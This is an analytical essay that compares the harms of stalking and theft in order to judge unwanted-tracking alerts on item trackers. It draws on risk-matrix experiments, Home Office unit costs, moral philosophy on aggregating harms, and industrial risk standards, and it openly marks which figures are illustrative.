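Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. Few researchers had tested the question, so this finding does not show that matrices fail to improve them.

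Sutherland and colleagues later ran two randomised online experiments to see how well people understand risk matrices. The matrices used the likelihood bands from the UK National Risk Register and five impact levels from "limited" to "catastrophic". The hazards were hypothetical floods called A and B. Participants answered simple questions about a risk's position, then 18 harder ones, such as which of two safety measures had reduced a risk's likelihood more.

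The first experiment randomly assigned 1,426 people in the UK to one of four formats.

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix with cells that grow as risk rises | 7.75 |
| Short written description | 7.21 |

Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the written description, by about half a question. People could read the standard matrix, answering 6.8 of the 8 simple questions correctly on average, but they had much more trouble comparing risks on it.

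The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested different labels. Some participants saw categories labelled 1 to 5, and others saw the same categories labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups were told that each level was five times the previous one. The average score was 7.61 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.39 with the larger numbers. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read directly from the larger numbers. But the larger numbers still produced higher scores when Sutherland and colleagues removed those questions.

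The labels helped more than the grid. People who saw the larger numbers in a written description with a separate key scored 10.91, slightly higher than the 10.32 scored by people who saw a standard matrix with the same numbers and key. A government that wants the public to compare stalking with theft might therefore do better to state how many times larger one number is than to draw a better table.

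Sutherland and colleagues also asked people whether a city should reduce a flood's likelihood or its impact when both options cost the same. In the first experiment, people chose to reduce impact about 55% of the time, an average of 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always choosing likelihood) to 1 (always choosing impact). This slight preference didn't depend on the format.

These results apply mainly to people new to matrices. The first experiment found no effect of format among participants with previous experience, though there may have been too few of them to detect one. Each grid also showed only one or two risks, and choices about imaginary floods may not predict well how someone would weigh a friend's safety against a stolen bicycle.

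In its leaflet *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, the Winton Centre, which ran the experiments, reports a score of 7 out of 18 for the standard matrix and 11 for a redesigned one with larger numbers and growing cells. The UK used the new shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. Most of the gain probably came from the numbers, since changing the shape of the cells made little difference in either experiment.

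The leaflet also describes studies in which participants preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. This preference could favour the wrong safeguard for trackers. Suppose the boundary between amber and green is at an expected harm of 10. One safeguard reduces a harm from 11 to 9, and another reduces a harm from 40 to 20. Only the first changes the colour, but the second prevents ten times as much harm. The Winton Centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

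Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, asked healthcare professionals to rate the same scenarios twice, once on a standard matrix and once by drawing a range to show their uncertainty. The two methods gave systematically different results, particularly for probability, so the choice of method matters. But a difference between two sets of opinions can't show which is more accurate.

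Weather forecasters can compare a warning with the storm that follows. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, report that matrices can produce perverse warnings and that forecasters have lacked objective ways to check them, and they propose a framework for doing so. A similar check on stalking assessments would take much longer, because assessors would have to record their ratings, follow the cases for years, and allow for any violence that the police or a safeguard had prevented.

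## Working the comparison in numbers

An assessor with both counts and unit costs can calculate expected harm directly. The table uses the Home Office's amended unit costs and Haslam and colleagues' estimates of the number of crimes in England and Wales in 2019–20.

| Offence | Number in the year | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 673 | £3,832,980 | £2.58 billion |
| Theft from the person | 389,890 | £1,840 | £0.72 billion |
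| Commercial theft | 9,623,180 | £550 | £5.29 billion |

Homicides did 3.6 times as much total harm as thefts from the person that year. One homicide does as much harm as about 2,080 thefts, which is the break-even ratio, and there were only 579 thefts for each homicide.

Commercial theft, mostly shoplifting and other theft from businesses, does about twice as much harm in total as homicide, even though each theft does far less. About 6,970 thefts equal the harm of one homicide (the break-even ratio), and there were roughly 14,300 thefts for each homicide. The survey estimate ranges from 6.6 million to 12.6 million thefts, but even the lowest figure gives £3.6 billion of harm. The survey also covers only nine of 21 business sectors, and the missing ones would add to the total.

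The current American military matrix would get one of these comparisons wrong. With the 1993 example numbers, it rates homicide Serious and commercial theft Medium, although the theft has twice the total cost. The calculation assumes that enough small losses can outweigh a death, which some people reject.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) uses the term "switching value" for the value at which an input would change the answer. In its example, a project needs an initial investment of £2 million and would stop being worthwhile if that rose to about £2.58 million. Here, homicide would fall to the level of theft from the person at a unit cost of £1.07 million and rise to the level of commercial theft at £7.86 million. Any unit cost between those figures gives the same ranking, so the large revision to police costs in May 2026 did not change it.

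### Pricing an average case of stalking

The harm from stalking is harder to quantify because its outcomes vary so much. A simple starting point is to count only the violence, using the rates from Rosenfeld's review.

- Serious violence: 6% × £15,880 = £953.
- Other violence: 32.7% × £6,850 = £2,240.
- Total: £3,193, or 1.7 thefts from the person.

If one case in 1,000 ends in the victim's death, the average cost per case rises by 0.001 × £3,832,980, or £3,833. This more than doubles the total to £7,026, equivalent to 3.8 thefts. Once the chance of death is above about 1 in 1,200, deaths cost more than all the other violence combined.

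Several of these inputs are only illustrative, and their errors don't all point the same way.

| Input | Where it comes from | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 6% and 32.7% violent | Mostly police, court and clinical samples | Too high for all stalking |
| £15,880 for serious violence | Average for one offence of violence with injury, however minor | Too low |
| £6,850 for other violence | Average for one offence with no injury | Too low |
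| 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Chosen for illustration | Probably too high for killings in England and Wales |
| Nothing for fear without violence | Left out to keep the example simple | Much too low |

The costs of violence are too low partly because they cover a single offence, and a stalker may attack the same person repeatedly. In *The economic and social costs of domestic abuse*, Oliver, Alexander and colleagues (2019) estimated costs over the whole period of abuse, on average an estimated three years, at £73,560 for a victim of violence with injury and £30,020 for one without injury. Using those figures would raise the cost of violence in an average stalking case from £3,193 to about £14,200. That is too high for most stalking, since it includes years of fear and anxiety caused by living with or leaving an abuser, but it shows how much too low the single-offence figures could be.

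Including police and court costs matters less. If an assessor counts only the consequences for victims, the violence costs £2,590 and a theft costs £1,110, so the break-even ratio is 2.3 instead of 1.7.

### How likely is a death?

British figures allow a rough check on the 1 in 1,000. Oliver and colleagues report 108 domestic homicides in the year to March 2017 and 1,946,000 victims of domestic abuse, about 20% of whom, or roughly 389,000 people, had been stalked. Even if all 108 homicide victims had been stalked, the death rate among stalking victims would be only about 1 in 3,600.

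The British figure, an upper limit for killings by partners and relatives, is well below the American estimate of 1 in 540 for women stalked by a partner. This isn't surprising, since the American murder rate was much higher. The British figure excludes killings by strangers, colleagues and acquaintances, but including them would also mean counting the many people stalked by those groups.

Stalking may cause suicides as well as homicides. The National Centre for Violence Against Women and Girls and Public Protection, a policing body, counts deaths that follow domestic abuse. Its report *Domestic Homicides and Suspected Victim Suicides 2020-2025* (2026) lists 125 domestic homicides and 150 suspected suicides by victims in the year to March 2025. A death rate based on homicides alone would leave out more than half of these 275 deaths.

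Dividing the 389,000 stalking victims by the 275 deaths gives about 1 death per 1,400 victims. This mixes figures from different years and assumes that all 275 people had been stalked, which is unlikely. It also counts every suicide as a result of the abuse. But the police can only include a suicide if they know about the abuse, so the count probably misses some. A rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore looks too high for killings, but it isn't absurd for all deaths.

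The break-even ratio for any chance of death, p, is:

Break-even ratio = (£3,193 + p × £3,832,980 + allowance for fear and disruption) ÷ £1,840

The table shows the ratio with no allowance and with an allowance of £8,400 per victim, the figure calculated earlier from invented shares of victims who suffer fear, depression and anxiety.

| Chance of death | Cost of deaths per case | Ratio with no allowance | Ratio with £8,400 allowance |
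|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £383 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 1 in 3,600 | £1,065 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £3,833 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| 1 in 540 | £7,098 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| 1 in 50 | £76,660 | 43.4 | 48.0 |

The bottom row uses the 2% homicide estimate, which the murder figures rule out for stalking as a whole. Someone who took that estimate from the literature without checking it would conclude that one case of stalking is as bad as more than 40 thefts, and almost all of that figure would come from the error in the estimate.

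If an assessor counts only violence and death, the ratio depends heavily on a small probability of death that nobody has measured well. The ratio is three times as high when that probability is 1 in 540 as when it is zero, and the available studies can't rule out much of that range.

### Adding fear and disruption

The £8,400 allowance for fear and disruption adds 4.6 thefts to the ratio, more than raising the death rate from zero to 1 in 540 does.

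For comparison, an official estimate by Oliver and colleagues puts the cost of domestic stalking without any violence at £29,680 per victim, in 2016–17 prices. This consists of £21,920 for emotional harm, £6,560 for lost work and £1,210 for health care. The Home Office said in *Sexual Offences and Stalking* (2022), a written answer to Parliament, that it had costed stalking only in the context of domestic abuse.

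The official estimate is much higher than £8,400 partly because it is based on more victims suffering lasting harm. Oliver and colleagues took their rates from a study of healthcare workers who reported being stalked by partners, relatives or close friends. In that study, 63% experienced fear, 22% depression and 70% anxiety or panic attacks, whereas the £8,400 figure is based on only 30% having anxiety. Oliver and colleagues also assume that the anxiety lasts almost three years, including the period of the stalking. They further assume that anxious or depressed people get less done at work, which accounts for nearly all the lost work, about 345 hours per victim, compared with about one hour for time off.

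Healthcare workers may not be typical, as Oliver and colleagues acknowledge. People who have suffered badly may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about stalking. Both the 70% and the invented 30% could easily be wrong.

The two estimates also cover different periods. The £29,680 covers a whole episode of stalking, which lasts 16.6 months on average and so falls in about 2.4 survey years. Dividing by 2.4 gives roughly £12,500 for each victim in each annual count, so the official method and the invented example give closer results than they first seem to.

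The unit costs of violence already include some fear, anxiety and lost work, so there is some double counting in the other direction too. The overlap is at most about £2,400 per case, or 1.3 thefts. An assessor with better data could remove it by counting only the cost of the worst harm each victim suffered, which is roughly what Oliver and colleagues do when different kinds of abuse happen together.

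Guesses about fear are still better than leaving it out, which amounts to pricing it at zero. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to judging proposals, advises officials to concentrate on pricing the effects most likely to decide between the options. For stalking, those effects are fear and anxiety.

### How one death can dominate an average

Suppose that 1,000 stalking cases turn out exactly as the rates above predict, with one death. The table counts violence and death only.

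| Worst outcome | Cases | Total cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violence | 612 | £0 | 0% |
| Other violence | 327 | £2.24 million | 32% |
| Serious violence | 60 | £0.95 million | 14% |
| Death | 1 | £3.83 million | 55% |

One case accounts for more than half the total cost. The average cost is £7,026, but the typical case costs nothing because most cases involve no violence.

The average is also very hard to measure. If the true death rate is 1 in 1,000, a well-run study of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of finding no deaths, a 37% chance of finding one, an 18% chance of finding two, and an 8% chance of finding three or more. The break-even ratio would be 1.7 with no deaths, 3.8 with one, 5.9 with two and 8.0 with three. Well-run studies of the same problem, using the same method, could therefore produce ratios that differ almost fivefold.

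Estimating the death rate to within about 50% either way would require a sample with around 16 deaths, and therefore about 16,000 cases, eight times as many as in the Kent police study. Linking police, health and death records for a whole country could provide enough cases, although it would still miss victims who never told anyone.

Adding an £8,400 allowance for every victim makes the average more stable. The death's share of the total falls from 55% to 25%, because most of the cost now comes from harms that many victims share.

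Common, less severe harms can cost more in total than rare deaths. Haslam and colleagues note that homicides made up less than 0.01% of crimes against individuals in 2019–20 but almost 4% of the cost. Violence with injury is far less severe, but with about 886,000 cases, it cost more than five times as much as homicide in total.

The same calculation applies to theft, since an owner who follows a tracker to a thief may be attacked. If one theft in 1,000 led to an injury, that would add only £16 to the average cost of a theft, and a one-in-a-million chance of death would add less than £4. Both probabilities are invented, and an owner who goes after a thief faces a much higher risk than the average victim.

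### Why a range is more useful than a colour

With the 1993 numbers, raising the chance that a stalking victim dies from one in a million to 1 in 1,010 more than doubles the break-even ratio for violence and death, from 1.7 to 3.8, but the rating on the military matrix stays at Serious. Raising the chance from 1 in 1,010 to 1 in 990 barely affects the ratio, but changes the rating to High.

A set of estimates shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. The low and high columns below each combine several favourable or unfavourable assumptions, so the true values probably lie between them, though they could fall outside that range. The violence rates in the middle column are a judgement, made on the basis that police and clinical samples probably overstate violence.

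| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence | 1.55% | 3% | 6% |
| Other violence | 8.45% | 17% | 32.7% |
| Chance of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fear and disruption | £3,600 | £8,400 | £12,500 |
| **Cost per stalking victim** | **£4,800** | **£11,100** | **£19,500** |
| Equivalent in thefts from the person | 2.6 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| Total for 1.9 million victims | £9.1 billion | £21.1 billion | £37.1 billion |

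Comparing these totals with theft requires an average cost for all household and personal thefts, many of which cost more than a stolen purse. The average unit cost of burglary, theft of vehicles, theft from vehicles and theft from the person, weighted by the number of each, is about £4,560. Multiplying this by the latest estimate of 2.7 million thefts gives £12.3 billion. This total is probably too high, because the 2.7 million includes thefts of bicycles and other items that tend to be worth less.

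Theft does more total harm than stalking in the low column, and stalking does more in the other two. The two totals are equal when the harm per stalking victim is about £6,500. If the older survey estimate of 1.4 million victims is right, this switching value rises to about £8,800, which is still below the middle estimate of £11,100.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter. The table starts with the middle column's figures and replaces one row, or both violence rows together, with the low figures and then the high ones.

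| Input changed | Cost per victim with low figure | Cost per victim with high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | £10,300 | £12,700 |
| Chance of death | £10,400 | £13,900 |
| Fear and disruption | £6,300 | £15,200 |

Stalking ranks below theft only when the low figure for fear and disruption is used, and with 1.9 million victims the gap is small. When the calculation counts only violence, the chance of death accounts for most of the harm, but it matters less than fear once fear is included. Advocates who rely on the murders may therefore be using the weaker half of their case, since most of the estimated harm comes from months of fear and anxiety among a very large number of living victims.

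Some effects don't fit in any of these rows. A victim may stop trusting new people, and her children may grow up being told not to answer the door. HM Treasury advises officials to count effects they can't price and to describe those they can't count. An assessor should list these effects beside the range, along with the sense of violation some people feel after a burglary.

These totals also cover all stalking and all theft, and most of both happens without a tracker. Someone designing an alert has to multiply the same cost per victim and cost per theft by the much smaller number of cases the alert would change.

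## Deciding whether severe harms deserve extra weight

By the Home Office's figures, theft from businesses does about twice as much total harm each year as homicide. Many people would still refuse to say that it matters more than 673 killings. Some may doubt the unit costs, but others think equal expected harm doesn't mean equal importance. An assessor can allow for the second view by multiplying the cost of each death by a weight. A weight of about two would make homicide count as much as theft from businesses.

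The unit cost of a death is already thousands of times that of a theft, so any extra weight needs its own justification. People offer several justifications, some of which don't apply to stalking.

### The case for simple addition

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding harms up, arguing that some finite number of mild headaches would together be worse than one person's death. The argument goes in small steps. Enough headaches are worse than one mild ankle sprain, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to severe mutilation, which is worse than a death if enough people suffer it. If A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

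The Home Office's unit costs imply a similar chain. One homicide costs as much as about 241 assaults with injury. An assault with injury costs as much as 2.3 assaults without injury, and an assault without injury costs as much as 3.7 thefts from the person. Multiplying these ratios gives the break-even ratio of about 2,080 thefts per homicide.

Anyone who thinks that no number of thefts could matter as much as a killing has to say where such a chain breaks. Breaking it at death, the obvious place, implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe, which Norcross finds hard to believe. The alternative is to deny that "worse than" is transitive, so that A could be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. Norcross imagines a tram driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Without transitivity,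 each option could be worse than one of the others, and every choice would then be wrong.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Anyone who does think so would then have to consider lowering the limit to 40, then to 30, and eventually banning private cars.

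One reply is that drivers accept the risk and benefit from the speed. Norcross answers that children don't choose to travel by road, and that exhaust fumes kill people who never go near a car. Another reply is that the government only lets people die, whereas killing someone to cure headaches is murder. But most people would be just as appalled by a man who let a baby drown so that he could catch a train and cure a town's headaches.

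The speed limit can also be explained by the tiny extra risk to each person, which may make faster roads worthwhile for almost everyone considered individually. Someone could accept this and still deny that many small losses add up to a death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, tries to answer this objection. Most people agree that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would probably die. They also think those risks are better than a very large number of day-long headaches. It follows that one death is better than the headaches. An opponent can reject the first step, but only by refusing to add up risks of death as well as headaches.

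### The case against adding harms across people

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, objects that many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. Likewise, if thieves steal handbags from 2,080 people, none of them suffers anything like the loss of a life. Taurek even concluded that, other things being equal, one could toss a coin between saving one stranger and saving five. A public body can hardly work on that basis, because it would have to treat a safeguard that prevents five killings as no better than one that prevents a single killing.

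Part of Taurek's argument is that if a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, and a bystander has the same duties as he does, then the bystander isn't obliged to save the life either. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions whether the two have the same duties, since only one stands to lose an arm. Likewise, an owner may care more about a bicycle than about a stranger's safety, but a regulator can't justify that preference in the same way, because the bicycle isn't theirs.

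The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also compares people one at a time. As Rüger (2018) summarises it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, an action is right if everyone could accept a principle that allows it, and a single person can reject a principle because of what it would do to them. The regulator therefore looks for the strongest individual complaint. A woman who will otherwise be killed has a stronger complaint than anyone who will lose a handbag, or even a van full of tools. On this view, she comes first however many thefts there are.

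Contractualism has more trouble explaining why it is better to save several lives than one, because each person has an equally strong complaint. Zhang (2024) argues in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon's solution fails and that individual complaints can justify counting the numbers in some conflicts but not others.

A second objection concerns repeated choices. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a blog post, sets out Derek Parfit's version. Suppose the rule is to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of a million people applies the rule once for each member, everyone gains a year but gives up 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years. Everyone ends up worse off than if the community had always chosen the minutes.

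This argument is strong when everyone is sometimes the one who needs help, but it is weaker for stalking. If regulators repeatedly favour owners, most people gain a little each time, but people leaving abusive partners may lose each time, and the small gains never make up for their losses.

### Counting only claims of similar strength

Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but would save that one person before sparing any number of others a very minor harm. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposes a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims that supports both of these plausible judgments.

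1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. It is stronger if they stand to gain more, and if they would be worse off without help.
2. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
3. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) judges whether a claim is strong enough to count against a more serious one by asking whether an onlooker could sympathise with someone who put their own weaker claim first. Few people would sympathise with an owner who let a stranger die to save a handbag, but they might sympathise with someone who did so to escape years of severe anxiety. So no number of stolen handbags would count against a killing, but enough cases of lasting anxiety might outweigh one.

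Voorhoeve's rule would change the comparison between theft and stalking less than this suggests, because deaths account for about £1,065 of the £11,100 cost per stalking victim in the earlier middle estimate, while fear and disruption account for £8,400. The theft of a carpenter's van may well be serious enough to weigh against some weeks of fear. A regulator who follows Voorhoeve would not let any number of thefts outweigh a killing, but could still weigh the combined harm of many thefts against the fear that stalking causes.

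The rule also has awkward consequences. Suppose a police force can pay for only one of three programmes:

- A prevents one killing.
- B spares 1,000 people years of severe anxiety.
- C prevents 100,000 van thefts.

If anxiety is serious enough to count against death, B beats A. If van theft is serious enough to count against anxiety, C can beat B. But van theft isn't serious enough to count against death, so A beats C. Whichever programme the force chooses, one of the others is better. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, examines two problems caused by this circular pattern and argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve them fails.

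Another difficulty with the rule, as *On Limited Aggregation* (a paper critical of Voorhoeve) states it, is that adding the same benefit to both programmes can change which one wins. Suppose C beats B in the earlier comparison, but each programme would also prevent one killing. The van thefts now compete with a killing and stop counting, while the anxiety still counts, so B wins.

All of these theories have some unpleasant results. Circular rankings are a particular problem for a regulator, because the choice can depend on which two options someone compares first. Giving death a large but finite weight avoids circular rankings, but it means accepting that some number of thefts would outweigh a killing.

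### Caution about uncertain outcomes

Attitudes to risk concern how much importance to give the bad possibilities when nobody knows which outcome will happen. This question is separate from how to add harms across people, because it arises even when only one person is affected.

The usual method is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational person may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes. In Buchak's example, someone chooses between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up is certain to be worth at least 1, and has an 80% chance of being worth at least 4, a 30% chance of at least 6, and a 1% chance of 7.

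- Expected utility: 1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.01 × 1) = 4.01.
- Risk-weighted, with each probability squared: 1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) = 3.10.

A risk-neutral person narrowly prefers the start-up, but the cautious person takes the stable job. Squaring is only one possibility, since Buchak allows people to have different attitudes to risk, including a preference for it.

The same method can show how much difference caution makes to the estimates for stalking. Suppose an assessor gives a 25% chance to the low estimate of £4,800 per victim, 50% to the middle estimate of £11,100 and 25% to the high estimate of £19,500. The expected cost is about £11,600. A cautious assessor starts from the worst figure and gives less credit for the chance that things are better:

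£19,500 − (0.75² × £8,400) − (0.25² × £6,300) ≈ £14,400

This degree of caution raises the estimated harm from stalking by about a quarter. The probabilities are invented, and an even-handed assessor would treat uncertainty about theft the same way. Buchak's theory also concerns a person's choices about their own prospects, so it doesn't settle how cautious a government should be on behalf of others.

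### Accidents that kill many people at once

Some safety regulators do give large accidents more than proportional weight. They use a frequency-number curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. A limit line on the same graph shows the highest frequency they will normally accept. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch engineering textbook, the line has this form:

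Maximum frequency of accidents with N or more deaths = C ÷ N^α

C is the maximum frequency for accidents with at least one death. Both axes are logarithmic, so the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a slope of −2 and a C of one in 1,000 per year. The middle column below uses the same C for comparison.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
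|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times as rare. The usual reason for the steeper slope is that the public reacts more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. A disaster can also cause political trouble and destroy confidence in the regulator.

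British practice has been less consistent. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major industrial hazards from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes a principle that judgements should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1. It noted that research had questioned giving extra weight to scale, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths.

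Even if this reason for extra weight holds for chemical plants, it doesn't apply to stalking, because stalkers usually attack one victim at a time. Another Dutch formula illustrates the difference. Advisers on flood defences proposed scoring a danger by its expected deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of deaths varies. Suppose a dyke has a 10% chance each year of failing and killing 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year, with a standard deviation of 300, so the dyke scores 1,000. Separate, independent killings that also average 100 a year have a standard deviation of about 10, so they score only about 130.

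A software fault that disabled every unwanted-tracking alert would raise the risk for many people at once, making the yearly number of killings harder to predict. The killings would still be separate crimes, and simple addition already counts each of them. Simple addition also accounts for a product's popularity. In TU Delft's example, a car with a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a fatal fault causes one death a century if 1,000 people own it, and 100 deaths a year if ten million do.

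### Who bears the risk

The case for extra protection is stronger when a few people bear most of the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE uses both a utility test, which compares total costs and benefits, and an equity test, which gives everyone a right to some minimum level of protection. Its usual upper limit on the annual risk of death is one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk.

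An invented example shows why the two tests can give different results. Suppose that delaying a tracker's alerts gives each of a million people a 2% better chance of recovering £340 of stolen property, a benefit of £6.80 each. The delay also leads to one extra killing a year on average, which costs £3.83 million.

| | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| People at extra risk | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
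| Extra chance of death for each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of that risk to each | £3.83 | £383 |
| Benefit to each | £6.80 | £6.80 |
| Total benefit minus total cost | £2.97 million | £2.97 million |

Adding up the benefits and harms favours the delay in both columns. But if the 10,000 are people leaving abusive partners, each of them bears a risk valued at £383 for a benefit valued at £6.80, while everyone else gets the benefit without the risk.

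In his version of contractualism, Johann Frick judges a policy by what each person can expect before anyone knows how things will turn out. In an example that Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99.

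Frick would choose the second vaccine because it gives every child a better prospect, even though about 1,000 children will probably die. A contractualist who looked only at the final outcome would choose the first, since a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick would reject a third vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whose names the doctors already knew, because those children could expect no benefit from it.

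On this view, the delayed alerts are acceptable when the risk is spread evenly, because everyone can expect to gain. If the risk is concentrated, they are unacceptable, because the strongest complaint against delaying alerts is worth about £376, while the strongest complaint against keeping them prompt is worth £6.80.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on what the decision-maker knows. In one of Rüger's cases, a villain will either kill the hostage in a weak glass box or disfigure 25 others in strong ones. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, Frick's view protects her. If the glass is painted so that nobody can see inside, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak box. A hostage's expected wellbeing is then 9.62 out of 10 if the villain fires at the weak box, compared with 9.52 if the other 25 are disfigured. Frick's view now allows the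 killing, although the paint doesn't change what will happen to the hostages. *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (2026) raises a similar problem with a vaccine that will kill anyone who has a particular gene, when exactly ten people have it but nobody knows which ten.

The objection has a practical version for trackers. A company that doesn't know which customers or bystanders have left abusive partners could argue that the victim might be any of them, so each person's risk is tiny. Accepting that argument would reward the company for not finding out. Many people in danger know that they are. An assessor should calculate the risk for them as a group, even if nobody can list their names.

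Dutch regulators accept higher risks from activities that people choose and enjoy, such as mountain climbing, than from a factory next door. Their limit for homes near hazardous sites is one in a million per year, a hundred times stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public. Someone tracked with a hidden tag has neither chosen the risk nor gained from it, so the Dutch limit seems the closer comparison.

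These limits are for industrial hazards, but they give a sense of scale. Earlier figures suggested that at most about one in 3,600 victims of domestic stalking is killed by a partner or relative in a year. That is above HSE's limit, but most of the danger comes from the stalker. Trackers alone would exceed HSE's limit only if they caused more than about a third of those deaths, and would exceed the Dutch limit if they caused more than about one in 280.

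### When a vivid outcome crowds out its probability

People may also give severe harms extra weight by mistake. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. They may treat a 1% chance almost like a 99% chance. When researchers vividly described cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water, people would pay no more to remove one risk of it than to remove a risk a tenth as large.

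Public pressure can lead governments to make this error too. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing adventure centres. HSE acknowledges that the historic risk of death was low and that regulators normally license only much more dangerous activities. Probability neglect is one possible explanation. HSE's explanation is that society expects very high standards from those who look after young people.

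A murder in which the killer used a tracker is the sort of event Sunstein has in mind. But probability neglect can also make people treat a real risk as if it didn't exist, and an owner who dismisses stalking with trackers as "rare" may be making that mistake. Sunstein suggests that people think more about probability when they can see what they must give up for a precaution, and cites a study in which frequent flyers were willing to spend less money and time to reduce the risk of an air disaster.

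An assessor can check for this error by asking what would happen if the chance of death were ten times lower. With a fixed weight on severity, the expected harm from deaths would also fall to a tenth. If the assessor would still demand the same safeguards against those deaths, the assessor is ignoring probability.

Likewise, if death gets unlimited weight, any product that might contribute to one extra killing would be unacceptable, however many people it helped. That would rule out cars, kitchen knives and mobile phones as well as trackers. Nor would it settle the dispute in favour of stalking victims, because owners have been attacked while following tags to thieves. The decision would depend on guesses about which design led to slightly fewer deaths, and theft would matter only as a tiebreaker.

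HSE's approach to industrial safety suggests a more workable method. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and it expects companies to spend more than its valuation unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten times the valuation, with the multiple rising as the risk approaches the intolerable level.

Giving deaths ten times their normal weight would raise the middle estimate for stalking from £11,100 to about £20,700 per victim. Stalking already did more total harm than theft on that estimate, so the ranking wouldn't change. On the low estimate, theft came first, but giving deaths about 5.4 times their normal weight would be enough to put stalking ahead. Publishing that figure lets readers see how much extra weight they would have to give deaths to change the ranking.

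## Choosing safeguards for trackers

A regulator can't decide how trackers should work just by ranking stalking above theft, because most stalking and theft would happen without trackers. If shoplifting doubled, theft would move up the ranking, but the case for unwanted-tracking alerts would be no weaker.

The decision depends on an alert's marginal effect, meaning how much stalking it prevents and how much property it causes owners to lose. Keep the alert if:

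V × h > R × r

- **V** is the number of stalking victims whom the alert helps in a year.
- **h** is the harm that it spares each of them.
- **R** is the number of stolen items that owners fail to recover because the alert warned the thief.
- **r** is what each of those recoveries would have been worth.

### A worked example

This example is for England and Wales. Apart from the £11,100 middle estimate of harm per stalking victim, the figures are invented.

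- Stalkers use item trackers against 20,000 people a year. The alert reaches 60% of them, and half of those find and remove the tag, so V is 6,000.
- Finding the tag spares each of them a tenth of the £11,100, so h is £1,110.
- Thieves take 135,000 tagged items a year. Tags would lead owners to 25% of these if nobody received an alert, but lead them to only 20% with alerts, so R is 6,750.
- The average recovered item is worth £500, which is r.

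The alert prevents about £6.7 million of stalking harm and costs owners about £3.4 million, so it is worth keeping. It would not be if finding a tag spared a victim less than about £560, or 5% of the harm. That could happen, because a stalker who loses a tag may keep telephoning and waiting outside the house. On the other hand, the example does not count the people who decide against hiding a tag because the alert would reveal it.

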